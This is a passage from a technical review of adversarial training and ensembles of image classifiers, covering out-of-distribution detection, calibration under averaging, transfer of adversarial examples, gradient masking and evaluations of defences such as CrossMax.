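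Suppose there are ten classes, so log K is 2.30. The members' mutual information is 0.05 on a clean image and 0.04 after a step of ε = 0.01. The normalized change Δ is (0.04 − 0.05)/2.30, or about −0.004. With a target of 0.5, the penalty is 5 × 0.504², or about 1.27. It would be zero only if the mutual information at the altered image rose to 1.20. The attack therefore searches for a nearby image on which the networks agree more, and training then increases their disagreement there.

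Everett and colleagues intended disagreement between the networks to grow with distance from the training data. Their method needs only the training images, unlike ACET, an earlier method that trains on noise images and needs a particular kind of noise. It resembles Stutz and colleagues' fading labels, but aims for disagreement between networks instead of low confidence in one network.

The target is extreme because it requires mutual information to rise by the full 2.30 at ε = 0.02, a change of 2% per pixel that leaves a digit perfectly readable. Five networks with one prediction each could not reach this, because the mutual information of five predictions is at most log 5, or 1.61. All the tests compared unfamiliar images with clean normal ones, so they do not show how often slight noise on a normal image would cause a false alarm.

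The networks can no longer train separately either, because the attack depends on all of them at once. Training on full-size ImageNet images took 39 GPU-hours instead of 14.

### Detection with few false alarms

Everett and colleagues argue that people stop trusting a detector that often raises false alarms. They therefore measured the area under the ROC curve only where at most 1% of normal images cause an alarm, and rescaled it so that random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. Doubling the score and subtracting 1 gives approximately the average share of unfamiliar images caught in that range, so a score of 0.62 means the detector caught about 24% of them on average.

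| Training images | Unfamiliar images | Ordinary | Label adversarial | Uncertainty adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | Clothing | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.92 |
| MNIST digits | Noise | 0.53 | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| Clothing | MNIST digits | 0.97 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Clothing | Noise | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| CIFAR-10 | Noise | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.97 |
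| SVHN | Noise | 0.89 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| ImageNet, 200 classes | Adaptiope | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| ImageNet, 200 classes | Noise | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.91 |

(Adaptiope is another collection of object pictures.)

Averaged over the ten tests, label adversarial training raised the score by only 0.003. It helped slightly on digits and clothing but did slight to moderate harm on most tests with house numbers or CIFAR-10. This matches the 2017 pattern, in which adversarial training helped on digits but hardly at all on house numbers. The one larger gain was on noise shown to the ImageNet networks.

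Uncertainty adversarial training improved eight of the ten scores, some greatly. When trained on digits, the ordinary ensemble detected only about 6% of pure noise images at these low false-alarm rates, while the ensemble with uncertainty adversarial training detected nearly all of them.

Adversarial training did not help with house numbers shown to CIFAR-10 networks, where it scored 0.68, against 0.75 for ordinary training. It also reduced accuracy on normal CIFAR-10 images by 5% and on the ImageNet classes by 7%, while the loss on the other data sets was within 2%. Everett and colleagues accept this loss of accuracy because they wanted a good detector more than a good classifier. They also call the method a Pareto improvement, meaning better in some respects and worse in none, but the CIFAR-10 results contradict that.

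On ImageNet, all three methods did poorly with real photographs. One possible reason is that every network there started from the same pretrained weights, which limits how much the ensemble members can differ.

### The same images after an attack

Everett and colleagues also altered the unfamiliar images to lower the ensemble's disagreement, using the same one-step attack as in their training method.

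| Training images | Attacked unfamiliar images | Ordinary | Label adversarial | Uncertainty adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | Clothing | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| Clothing | MNIST digits | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.99 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| ImageNet, 200 classes | Adaptiope | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.53 |

Label adversarial training gave no protection and was often slightly worse than ordinary training. That makes sense, because its attacks start from normal images and try to change the predicted class. In a small example with single networks, *HALO* (2025) shows that training on attacked normal inputs made a network classify all of them correctly but did not stop attacks from making unfamiliar inputs look normal. The network resisted both kinds of attack only after it had trained on both.

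In another test, *An Algorithm for Out-Of-Distribution Attack to Neural Network Encoder* (2020) averaged six adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks. Their AUROC on attacked unfamiliar images was 0.500, no better than guessing. Combining ensembling with adversarial training can therefore fail completely, but the test included no ordinary ensemble for comparison, so we can't tell whether adversarial training helped or hurt.

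Uncertainty adversarial training seems to protect well, but one score suggests the attack was too weak. On CIFAR-10, the attack raised the detection score for house numbers from 0.68 to 0.84. An effective attack cannot make detection easier, because an attacker trying to avoid detection can always leave the image unchanged. The ensemble had trained on this kind of step, and its members probably learned to disagree more in response. Everett and colleagues note that several smaller steps would make a stronger attack, which they left to future work. The scores in the table are therefore at best an upper limit on how well the method resists attack.

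### The baseline called a deep ensemble

Everett and colleagues also report that deep ensembles did much worse than the other methods. On clean images, their "deep ensemble" scored 0.55 when networks trained on digits were shown clothing, and 0.50 when networks trained on CIFAR-10 were shown house numbers. But this baseline was the label adversarial ensemble with dropout switched off at test time, so it differs from the ordinary ensemble both in its training and in making 5 predictions instead of 50.

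Comparing the ensemble that had dropout off at test time with the label adversarial ensemble isolates the effect of test-time dropout, which was large. When networks trained on clothing images were tested on digits, turning dropout off lowered the score from 0.99 to 0.58. The low scores are therefore not evidence that adversarial training harms a deep ensemble. They also can't be used to judge a deep ensemble trained only on clean images, because the study did not include one. The fair test of adversarial training compares the ordinary and label adversarial ensembles, both with dropout on.

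The scores may also depend on the choice of mutual information as the uncertainty measure. Everett and colleagues preferred it to the entropy of the averaged prediction, which Lakshminarayanan and colleagues had used, because earlier work had found mutual information better for detecting unfamiliar inputs.

All the ensembles trained for only ten passes through the data, whereas networks often train on CIFAR-10 for a hundred or more. Undertrained members may disagree for different reasons than well-trained ones. Because label adversarial training makes the task harder, it may also have needed more time than ordinary training to show a benefit.

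### A cubic curve and a joint ensemble

*Deep Gaussian Mixture Ensembles* (El-Laham, Dalmasso and colleagues, 2023) includes a small ablation that compares adversarial training with dropout. Unlike the members of a standard ensemble, the members here train together. At each round, the method estimates how likely each member is to have produced each training example, then trains each member mostly on the examples it explains best. This lets different members model different peaks of a distribution.

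In one test the target was x³ with probability 0.7 and −x³ with probability 0.3, plus noise. The new method learned both branches and their proportions, while a standard deep ensemble covered them with wide Gaussians. Training the members jointly can fix this misspecification, as it could in the earlier example with two peaks.

For the ablation, El-Laham and colleagues used a simpler version with only the x³ branch and trained five networks on inputs between −4 and 4. The predicted uncertainty was about right inside that range but too small just outside it, from −5 to −4 and from 4 to 5. Adding dropout and adversarial training increased the predicted uncertainty there.

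The paper shows this only in plots, one each for neither method, dropout, adversarial training, and both. It gives scores only for adding dropout. A dropout rate of 5% improved the NLL from 7.50 to 4.86 outside the range and worsened it from 2.55 to 2.59 inside. Without scores for adversarial training, it is unclear whether its wider predictions were also better, or whether it added anything to dropout.

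### Explanations that depend on uncertainty

In *Generating Interpretable Counterfactual Explanations By Implicit Minimisation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainties*, Schut, Key and colleagues (2021) used adversarially trained ensembles to generate counterfactual explanations. A counterfactual explanation is a small change to an input that would change the classifier's decision, such as the extra stroke that turns a 4 into a 9. Their method changes the input step by step until the ensemble predicts the new class with high confidence. If the ensemble also makes high-confidence predictions on meaningless images, the search can end at one of them.

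The paper also tests the ensemble's uncertainty on medical data, using measurements of breast tumour cells as normal inputs and random numbers as unfamiliar ones. Entropy did not distinguish the two for a single network trained without adversarial examples, but it separated them clearly for an ensemble of 50 adversarially trained networks. Either the number of networks or the training method could be responsible, because the paper shows no results on these data for an ordinary ensemble or a single adversarially trained network.

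On MNIST, Schut and colleagues varied ensemble size and adversarial training separately, but they scored the explanations and not the uncertainty. Their score measures the realism of an altered image by comparing how well it is reconstructed by a network trained only on images of the new class and by one trained on the original class. Realism improved with more members, up to about ten. Adversarial training also improved realism but led to larger changes to the image.

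This is weak evidence that the combination makes ensembles less confident about unrealistic inputs. Adversarial training can also make the gradients follow a digit's strokes instead of scattered pixels, as one of the paper's figures shows. The search follows those gradients, so its results could become more realistic even if the ensemble's uncertainty had not improved.

### The missing experiment

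To separate the two effects, researchers would have to train single networks and ensembles of several sizes, each with and without adversarial examples, and score them all on the same unfamiliar data. The 2017 test on letters remains the closest to this, since it varied both factors, but it reported only histograms. Jain et al. and Everett et al. each compared training methods at a single ensemble size, so they measured what adversarial training adds to an ensemble of four or five networks but not whether the effect fades as the ensemble grows.

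No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have run the full comparison. This may be partly because later work such as *NOMU* dropped adversarial training from the method. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) includes adversarial training in a comparison of 56 single networks on unfamiliar images, but has no ensembles. *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (2021) tests ensembles and an adversarially trained network against attacks on their confidence, but in separate experiments.

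*Improving Calibration through the Relationship with Adversarial Robustness* (2020) finds that a network's confidence is less reliable on images that are easy to attack, and softens each training label according to how easy its image is to attack. It combines this method with ensembles to improve calibration under distribution shift. The method uses attacks only to adjust the labels and does not train the networks on adversarial examples.

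*On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* (Jordahn, Jensen et al., 2025) made a similar comparison for another change to the ensemble members. It replaced ordinary networks with approximate Bayesian ones, which also improve a single model's probabilities, and tested ensembles of different sizes. Once the ensembles were large enough, those made of ordinary networks did better on normal data, while those made of Bayesian networks did better on out-of-distribution measures. An experiment with one ensemble size and only normal test data would not have shown this, and it could miss a similar difference with adversarial training.

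## How adversarial training changes calibration and the detection of unfamiliar inputs

Researchers have tested adversarial training much more thoroughly on single networks than on ensembles. In the best-controlled comparison, training on weak attacks improved a network's calibration and slightly worsened its detection of unfamiliar images, while training on strong attacks clearly worsened both. Averaging the predictions of several such networks may make the combined predictions underconfident, but the evidence for this comes from experiments with training methods other than adversarial training.

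### One network design at increasing attack strength

*One Model, Many Behaviors*, from January 2026, compares 56 ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet. Some were trained against projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that takes several small gradient steps and keeps the total change within a limit. One series limits the change to each colour value of each pixel, as in FGSM. The other limits the length of the whole change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. An image here has 150,528 colour values, so a length of 3, spread evenly, changes each value by 0.8% of its range.

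| Limit on the attack | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 75.9% | 3.5% | 0.889 | 42.3% |
| Length 0.5 | 73.2% | 1.6% | 0.875 | 48.1% |
| Length 1 | 70.5% | 3.4% | 0.860 | 51.6% |
| Length 3 | 62.9% | 9.1% | 0.799 | 65.7% |
| Length 5 | 56.2% | 12.7% | 0.745 | 71.3% |
| 0.2% per colour value | 73.8% | 1.2% | 0.873 | 48.4% |
| 0.8% per colour value | 69.1% | 4.8% | 0.834 | 59.0% |
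| 1.6% per colour value | 63.9% | 8.9% | 0.803 | 65.5% |
| 3.1% per colour value | 54.6% | 13.3% | 0.706 | 73.2% |

The last two columns are averages over 21 detectors and eight sets of unfamiliar images, which range from objects outside the ImageNet classes to handwritten digits. The false-positive rate is the share of one group (normal or unfamiliar) that a detector misclassifies when its threshold is set so that it classifies 95% of the other group correctly.

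The 1% step in the 2017 recipe lies between the rows for 0.8% and 1.6%, where accuracy was 7 to 12 points lower than with ordinary training. The recipe should reduce accuracy by less, because it uses a one-step attack and half of its loss comes from clean images. But a step that is harmless on digits may still be large for ImageNet.

Training on weak attacks more than halved the ECE, while training on strong attacks raised it to over three times its original value. ECE does not show whether a network is overconfident or underconfident, but the paper notes that adversarial training compresses the margins between the softmax inputs, which would lower confidence. A likely explanation is that the ordinary network was slightly overconfident, training on weak attacks corrected this, and training on strong attacks lowered confidence more than accuracy. If so, the network with 56.2% accuracy had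 an average confidence of about 43.5%, although the same ECE could also come from an average confidence of about 69%.

Detection did not improve with calibration. At a length of 0.5, the ECE was near its best, but the false-positive rate had risen from 42% to 48%. Each row describes a single network, so chance differences in training may explain part of this small increase, but they cannot plausibly explain the steady decline in detection at higher strengths.

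### Why some detectors lose more than others

Detectors based on confidence got much worse as accuracy fell, while those based on distance got only moderately worse. The nearest-neighbour detector, for example, measures the distance between an image's internal features and those of training images.

Part of the reason is that networks are usually less confident about normal images they misclassify, so a confidence-based detector can mistake these images for unfamiliar ones. Across the 56 networks, confidence had an AUROC of 0.907 when the normal images were correctly classified and 0.677 when they were misclassified. The nearest-neighbour detector scored 0.891 and 0.840 in the same two cases. GRAM, which uses statistics of the features at many depths, scored 0.897 in both.

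The AUROC for all normal images is the average of the two groups' AUROCs, weighted by each group's share of the images. If both groups' AUROCs stay fixed while accuracy falls from 75.9% to 56.2%, the overall AUROC falls from 0.852 to 0.806 for confidence and from 0.879 to 0.869 for nearest neighbours. But the average over all 21 detectors fell by 0.144 between those two networks. Extra mistakes therefore explain only a small part of the drop, and the detectors' scores must also have become worse at separating normal images from unfamiliar ones.

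None of the 21 detectors uses disagreement between networks, so the study provides no direct evidence about that approach. The entropy of an ensemble's averaged prediction, which Lakshminarayanan and colleagues used, depends on confidence and should have the same problem.

### How the choice of networks reverses the result

*Beyond Accuracy*, a 2025 study of 326 image classifiers (unrelated to the satellite-image study with the same title), found that adversarial training can appear to improve or impair calibration, depending on the networks compared. Grabinski and colleagues had reported an improvement in 2022. The 2025 study also found an improvement with their three ResNet designs, where the average ECE was 0.272 for ordinary networks and 0.088 for adversarially trained ones.

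The researchers then compared eleven pairs of networks, mostly transformers and newer convolutional networks. The calibration error was 0.0056 for the ordinary networks and 0.0068 for the adversarially trained ones. These numbers are much smaller than the earlier ones because they combine ECE with another error that is averaged over classes. The evidence that adversarial training harmed calibration is weak, since the difference passed only a lenient significance threshold of 0.2. The fall in accuracy, from 82% to 74%, was much clearer.

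The result for the three ResNets depends on an unusually bad baseline. The ECE of 0.088 is almost the same as the 0.089 that *One Model, Many Behaviors* reports for a ResNet-50 trained on attacks of 1.6%. But the matching ordinary network in that paper had an ECE of 0.035, so adversarial training made calibration worse.

The baseline ECE of 0.272 is also too high to come from overconfidence alone. Confidence cannot exceed 100%, so an overconfident network's ECE cannot exceed its error rate, and ordinary networks with these architectures misclassify only about a quarter of ImageNet images.

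Newer training recipes may be the cause. Many of them use mixup, which blends two training images and their labels, or label smoothing, which moves some of the label's probability to the other classes. In the 2026 study, nine of ten newer recipes gave a higher ECE than the original ResNet-50. One recipe that uses both had an accuracy of 80.9% and an ECE of 0.413, at least half of which must be underconfidence. If some of the ordinary ResNets were trained with such a recipe, the adversarially trained ones looked good mainly because the baseline was so underconfident. This is a conjecture, but it fits the numbers better than the idea that adversarial training corrected overconfidence.

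Across all 326 classifiers, robustness to attacks had no significant correlation with calibration error.

### Drawings, silhouettes and corrupted photographs

*Beyond Accuracy* reports how much of its normal accuracy a network keeps on shifted images. Over the same eleven pairs, ordinary networks kept 66% on corrupted photographs and adversarially trained ones kept 62%. On sketches, silhouettes and other changes of style, ordinary networks kept 60% and adversarially trained ones kept 63%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

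A small gain on changes of style is plausible because adversarially trained networks rely more on shape. On pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, 72% of their decisions followed the shape, compared with 29% for ordinary networks. But they started from a lower accuracy. Multiplying the averages gives them an accuracy of roughly 47% on the changed styles, compared with 49% for ordinary networks. On corrupted photographs, the figures are roughly 46% and 54%.

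These averages do not separate small ε from large, but the accuracies of the ResNet-50 series show how much each network would have to gain to match the ordinary network under shift. With attacks of length 0.5, the network keeps 96.5% of the ordinary network's accuracy on normal images, so the fraction of its own accuracy that it keeps under shift would have to be about 4% higher, in relative terms, than the ordinary network's. With attacks of length 5, that fraction would have to be 35% higher. The relative gain on changed styles over the eleven pairs was 5%. Weak adversarial training could therefore be slightly more accurate than ordinary training on changed styles, while strong adversarial training very probably could not. This calculation combines separate experiments, and a direct test at several strengths could give a different answer.

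### Averaging networks that are already calibrated

Averaging also changes confidence, which is a further problem for an ensemble of adversarially trained networks. Suppose there are two equally common classes and two networks that rely on different clues. Each clue points to the correct class 80% of the time, and the clues err independently. Each network assigns a probability of 0.8 to the class its clue points to, so both are perfectly calibrated.

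The networks agree 68% of the time. When they do, their average confidence is 0.8, but they are right 94% of the time (0.64/0.68), because two independent predictions are better evidence than one. When they disagree, the average is 0.5, which matches their accuracy. The ensemble is therefore underconfident, with an ECE of about 0.10 (0.68 × 0.14).

The table shows what happens if the networks are right just as often but state a different confidence:

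| Confidence of each network | ECE of each network | ECE of the average |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 0.7 | 0.10 | 0.16 |

The overconfident networks make the best-calibrated ensemble. Training that lowers each network's confidence from 0.9 to 0.8 makes the individual networks perfectly calibrated but more than triples the calibration error of their averaged prediction.

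Rahaman and Thiery (2020), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles*, proved a general version of this for two classes. They measured overconfidence by

$$\mathrm{DC}(p) = \mathbb{E}\big[(\mathbf{1}_{Y=1} - p)^2 - p(1-p)\big],$$

where p is the predicted probability of class 1. The first term is the actual squared error, and the second is the squared error to expect if p were correct. DC is positive for overconfident predictions and negative for underconfident ones. For an average of several networks,

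$$\mathrm{DC}(\bar p) = \text{average DC of the members} - 2\,\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}_m(p_m)].$$

In the example with a confidence of 0.8, each network has a DC of 0. The networks disagree 32% of the time, with a variance of 0.09 when they do, so their average has a DC of −0.058. Averaging lowers DC more when the networks disagree more.

### Ensembles trained on blended images

Rahaman and Thiery found the same effect in networks trained with mixup. They averaged 20 predictions from either Monte Carlo dropout or SWAG, which draws networks from a Gaussian distribution fitted to the weights. On CIFAR-100, averaging raised the ECE from 4.9% to 9.1% for dropout and from 3.3% to 5.5% for SWAG. On CIFAR-10, the ECE rose by about one percentage point for both.

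In *Combining Ensembles and Data Augmentation can Harm your Calibration*, Wen, Jerfel and colleagues (2020) tested deep ensembles of four networks, dropout and BatchEnsemble. On both CIFAR data sets, mixup made all three more accurate but worse calibrated. In plots of confidence against accuracy for BatchEnsemble, only the models trained with mixup were underconfident, and the ensemble was more underconfident than the single network. Strong label smoothing also harmed the calibration of ensembles. On ImageNet, mixup raised BatchEnsemble's ECE only slightly, from 2.0% to 2.1%.

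They attribute the problem to soft labels. A label of 70% cat and 30% dog trains a network to be less confident, and averaging predictions then adds more uncertainty. To fix this, they applied mixup only to classes on which the model was currently overconfident, such as cats and dogs. For BatchEnsemble on the CIFAR data, this reduced the ECE to less than a fifth of its value with ordinary mixup, while accuracy fell by at most 0.2 percentage points.

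Adversarial training keeps hard labels, so this explanation does not apply directly, but it may still lower confidence in another way. If images of different classes lie close enough together, their adversarial copies can nearly coincide while carrying different labels, and the network then has to give both classes some probability. The equation for DC applies to any ensemble, however its members were trained. But no one has measured whether adversarially trained members are calibrated or underconfident before averaging, or how much they disagree. If the explanation for the ResNet-50 series is right, training with strong attacks produces underconfident members, and averaging them would make the calibration worse. Even training with weak attacks could harm an ensemble's calibration, because it brings single networks close to calibration and leaves little overconfidence for averaging to correct.

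Low confidence might help a model detect unfamiliar inputs. On a toy problem with five clusters, Wen and colleagues' mixup ensemble was confident only close to the training data, while an ordinary ensemble was confident almost everywhere. But *One Model, Many Behaviors* reports that a ResNet-50 trained with mixup had an average detection AUROC of 0.841 on real photographs, against 0.889 for ordinary training.

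### Fitting the correction to the ensemble

The closest evidence that involves attacks comes from *Improving Calibration through the Relationship with Adversarial Robustness*. Qin, Wang and colleagues found that networks were generally most overconfident on easily attacked images, although on ImageNet they were fairly well calibrated on the very easiest. Their method softens each image's training label according to how easy the image is to attack.

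The method sorts training images into ten groups by the size of the change needed to alter the predicted class, and softens the labels of each group separately. After each pass through the data, it compares confidence with accuracy on held-out images from the matching group. If confidence is too high, it lowers the target probability of the correct class for that group. This tests label smoothing guided by adversarial attacks rather than adversarial training.

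Qin and colleagues combined the method with ensembles of five in two ways. They either fitted the labels to each network separately and averaged the results, or used the confidence and accuracy of the averaged prediction to set one set of labels for all five. The table gives the average ECE on corrupted images:

| Labels | CIFAR-10, single | CIFAR-10, ensemble | ImageNet, single | ImageNet, ensemble |
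|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 16.7% | 6.5% | 10.7% | 4.2% |
| Same smoothing for all images | 10.1% | 4.6% | 8.1% | 4.7% |
| Smoothing by group, fitted to each network | 6.4% | 5.5% | 6.9% | 5.1% |
| Smoothing by group, fitted to the ensemble | – | 4.4% | – | 4.0% |

On ImageNet, the better calibrated the single networks were, the worse calibrated their ensemble was. Smoothing by group had cut the ECE of a single CIFAR-10 network by more than half, but averaging five such networks reduced it only slightly further. Fitting the labels to the ensemble gave the best result on both data sets, though on ImageNet it was only slightly better than an ordinary ensemble. The scores do not show whether the networks were overconfident or underconfident, but the natural explanation is that averaging made underconfident networks more so, which is how Wen and colleagues interpret the results for label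 smoothing.

Qin and colleagues also measured the ECE of single networks trained on adversarial examples with the fading labels of Stutz and colleagues. On normal images, the ECE was 2.4% for CIFAR-10, compared with 2.5% for ordinary training, and 8.0% for CIFAR-100, compared with 6.1%. The method that had removed overconfidence on noise images therefore did little or nothing to improve calibration on normal ones.

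Rahaman and Thiery recommend a simpler correction. They average the networks first and then fit a single temperature to the averaged prediction. In the example with two clues, a temperature of 0.5 squares the odds, which turns 0.8 into 0.94, leaves 0.5 unchanged, and makes the ensemble perfectly calibrated. They found that this method can halve the ECE of a standard deep ensemble when there is little training data. It should also work for adversarially trained members, since the fitted temperature can raise or lower confidence.

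Like any fitted temperature, this one may not suit shifted images. A temperature below 1 also raises confidence on those images, and Rahaman and Thiery found that their CIFAR-10 ensembles became more overconfident as images got further from the training images. Some underconfidence on normal images may therefore be worth keeping if the ensemble will be used on shifted ones.

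## Inputs chosen by an attacker

An attacker picks inputs because a particular network fails on them. The blurred photographs and house numbers in earlier tests were unfamiliar but not chosen this way. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues considered adversarial examples a particularly hard kind of out-of-distribution input. Averaging separately trained networks gives little protection against them, and the one-step adversarial training in the 2017 recipe gives less than it seems to. Training on stronger attacks works much better, though it reduces accuracy on normal images.

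### Why the average is easy to attack

Adversarial examples often transfer, so an example made to fool one network fools others too. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, changed the colour values of ImageNet photographs by up to 6% of their range. Images altered to fool the network Inception v4 raised the error rate of another network, Inception v3, from 22% to 44%. The members of a deep ensemble share a design and a training set, so they probably have even more weaknesses in common than these two networks do.

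An attacker who knows the members' weights doesn't have to rely on transfer. The gradient of the averaged probability is the average of the members' gradients, so the attacker can follow it just as with a single network. Suppose, for simplicity, that each member computes a linear score and the ensemble averages the scores. Let each weight be the sum of a part that all members share, with variance ρ, and a part that is the member's own, with variance 1 − ρ. If both parts are Gaussian with mean zero, an FGSM step changes the average score in proportion to

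$$\sqrt{\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{M}}.$$

With ρ = 0.5 and five members, this is 0.77 of the value for one network, so the attacker needs a step about 1.3 times as large. With the same ρ and infinitely many members, the step has to be 1.4 times as large. Even with ρ = 0, five members only raise the required step to 2.2 times that for one network.

Averaging probabilities instead of scores limits the damage from one badly fooled member. Suppose there are two classes and four members favour the right one by a score difference of 2, while an attack has pushed the fifth to −10. The mean score difference is −0.4, so averaging scores gives the wrong class, but the mean probability of the right class is still 0.70. The attacker then has to fool several members at once, which is easier when an input that fools one member also fools others.

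Experiments confirm that this is possible. In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) attacked ten networks that they had fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 2.4% per colour value. Their own method of combining the predictions was 17 times as accurate as standard ensembling. Since accuracy cannot exceed 100%, the standard ensemble must have been right less than 6% of the time. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) reports that an ordinary multi-step attack was also extremely effective against randomized ensembles whose members had trained only on clean data. The attack found changes that fooled every member, which the paper attributes to their shared architecture.

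Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, measured how much a group of networks shares the same weaknesses by counting the distinct altered images needed to fool most of the group. If one altered copy of a digit fools six of ten networks and another fools three more, two copies fool 90% of the group. They compared three groups of MNIST classifiers. The networks in the first group differed only in starting weights, as in a deep ensemble. Those in the second also differed in training methods and data splits, and those in the third differed in architecture as well. Fooling most of the third group took substantially more distinct images than fooling most of either other group. Part of the difference may come from the third group's convolutional networks, which could be harder to fool individually.

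They then trained 20 varied networks further on labels from a single teacher network. After this, far fewer distinct attacks were needed to fool 85% of the group, although attacks on the individual networks succeeded about as often as before. So testing each member separately does not show how well the group would resist attacks.

### Combined defences

*Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2017) tested three combinations of defences, rather than averages of ordinary networks, against an attacker who knew how each combination worked. The attacker defeated all three with small changes to the input.

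One ensemble combined a general classifier for handwritten digits with 20 specialists, each trained on a subset of the classes. Its designers expected that no attack could fool all of them. For every image they tried, He et al. found changes that made the general classifier and every relevant specialist agree on a wrong digit. These changes were 1.81 times as large as those needed to fool a single network. In the linear example, 21 networks with nothing in common would require changes 4.6 times as large.

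They also combined three detectors of adversarial examples and rejected an image if any detector flagged it. On CIFAR-10, this increased the length of the necessary change from 0.11 to 0.18, which is still only about 0.3% of the range per colour value if spread evenly. The necessary change stayed small partly because adversarial examples again transferred. Those made to evade either of two detectors also evaded the third more than 90% of the time, although those made for the third evaded the others only about 20% of the time.

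### How one-step training can hide a weakness

In one-step adversarial training, a network can lower its training loss without becoming robust. FGSM, the one-step attack, uses the slope of the loss at the original image for the whole step, so the network can bend the loss near each training image until that slope points in a harmless direction.

If an input has a single pixel, the loss might be 0.1 at the pixel's original value, 0.1 after a step down and 3 after a step up, yet rise slightly just below the original value. FGSM follows that local slope, so it steps down to a loss of 0.1 and misses the loss of 3. A robust network with a loss of 0.1 everywhere would get the same training loss, so training doesn't favor the robust network. Researchers call this gradient masking.

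Tramèr and colleagues showed that adversarial training can weaken the attack used in training. They used a one-step variant of FGSM that moves each image towards the network's least likely class. On an ordinary Inception v3, this attack reached on average 19% of the loss that a multi-step attack reached. On a version adversarially trained with the one-step attack, it reached only 7%. Attacks computed from that version's gradients were also weaker against other networks, which suggests that training had made the attack itself worse.

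They then added a small random step before the gradient step, to get away from the distorted area around the original image. These are the error rates on ImageNet:

| Attack | Ordinary training | One-step adversarial training | Ensemble Adversarial Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0% | 22.0% | 24.2% |
| One step | 69.6% | 26.6% | 43.3% |
| Random step, then one step | 80.0% | 64.8% | – |
| Worst attack transferred from other networks | 51.2% | 40.8% | 33.4% |

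The adversarially trained network was almost immune to the attack used in training, but the random step raised its error rate from 27% to 65%. Even attacks computed on other networks did more harm than the one-step attack computed from its own gradient, which should have been the most harmful.

In early work on adversarial training, Goodfellow and colleagues measured their large improvement with FGSM itself, so the improvement could reflect masking rather than robustness. Everett and colleagues used a weak one-step attack on disagreement scores, which raises the same doubt.

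Masking may be less of a problem for the 2017 recipe, because its steps are only 1% of each feature's range and a loss is usually closer to a straight line over short distances. But such small steps train the network to resist only changes of up to 1%, while the standard test on CIFAR-10 allows changes of up to 3.1%.

Results on handwritten digits are again a poor guide to results on photographs. Tramèr and colleagues point out that rounding every pixel to black or white makes MNIST networks about as robust as adversarial training does. No such simple trick is available for photographs.

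### Examples from other networks

Their remedy, Ensemble Adversarial Training, produces a single network despite its name. Half of each training batch consists of adversarial examples, computed either on the network being trained or on one of several fixed, pretrained networks, with the source chosen at random for each batch. The new network cannot weaken attacks computed on the fixed networks, so it has to learn to classify those examples correctly.

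The last column of the table is for an Inception v3 trained with three fixed networks. This model had the lowest error rate against transferred attacks, 33.4%, but was slightly less accurate on clean images. A larger network trained this way came first among 70 entries in the opening round of a 2017 competition in which attackers could not see the defending networks.

Tramèr and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not protect against an attacker who knows the weights and either takes several steps or starts with a random one. Under those attacks, its error rates were similar to those of ordinary one-step adversarial training. *On Norm-Agnostic Robustness of Adversarial Training* (2019) described multi-step training as the basis of the most advanced robust models. Averaging networks can also help attackers produce stronger transferred attacks. In *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025),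 attacks computed on the average of two ordinary networks transferred better than earlier attacks, including to adversarially trained networks.

*Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training* (2020) reports that one-step training can make models robust to both one-step and multi-step attacks when penalties are added to the training loss. The 2017 recipe has no such penalty.

### Ensemble everything everywhere

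Gradient masking can also mislead researchers who test with strong attacks. The usual test is AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that counts a model as fooled on an image if any of them succeeds. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) introduced AutoAttack and retested 49 defences with it. In all but one case, accuracy was lower than the defence's designers had reported, and in eight cases the difference was more than 30 percentage points.

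Fort and Lakshminarayanan proposed a defence that did well on AutoAttack without adversarial training. The network receives several copies of an image together, at resolutions from 32 × 32 down to 4 × 4 pixels, with random noise, shifts and colour changes. It also makes predictions from its intermediate layers. Fort and Lakshminarayanan had noticed that when an attack makes a network classify a dog as a car, the intermediate layers still mostly indicate a dog.

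They combined the layers' predictions with a method called CrossMax instead of averaging them. CrossMax subtracts each predictor's highest score from all of that predictor's scores, then subtracts each class's highest remaining score from all of that class's scores. It then takes the median score for each class, or the third-highest in the version for layers.

Suppose three predictors score the classes dog and car. The first two give (5, 2) and (4, 2), and the third, fooled by an attack, gives (0, 12). The average scores are 3 for the dog and 5.3 for the car, so the car wins. Subtracting each predictor's highest score from both of its scores gives (0, −3), (0, −2) and (−12, 0). The second step subtracts the highest score for each class, which is now 0, so it changes nothing. The medians are 0 for the dog and −2 for the car, so the dog wins and the fooled predictor no longer decides the result.

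Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported accuracies under AutoAttack of about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, comparable to or better than the best adversarially trained networks at the time. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, retrained it with the published code, which gave slightly lower accuracy on CIFAR-10, and built stronger attacks. Each row from the 500-step attack to the longer attack adds to the one before:

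| Attack | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-100 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| Multi-step attack with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
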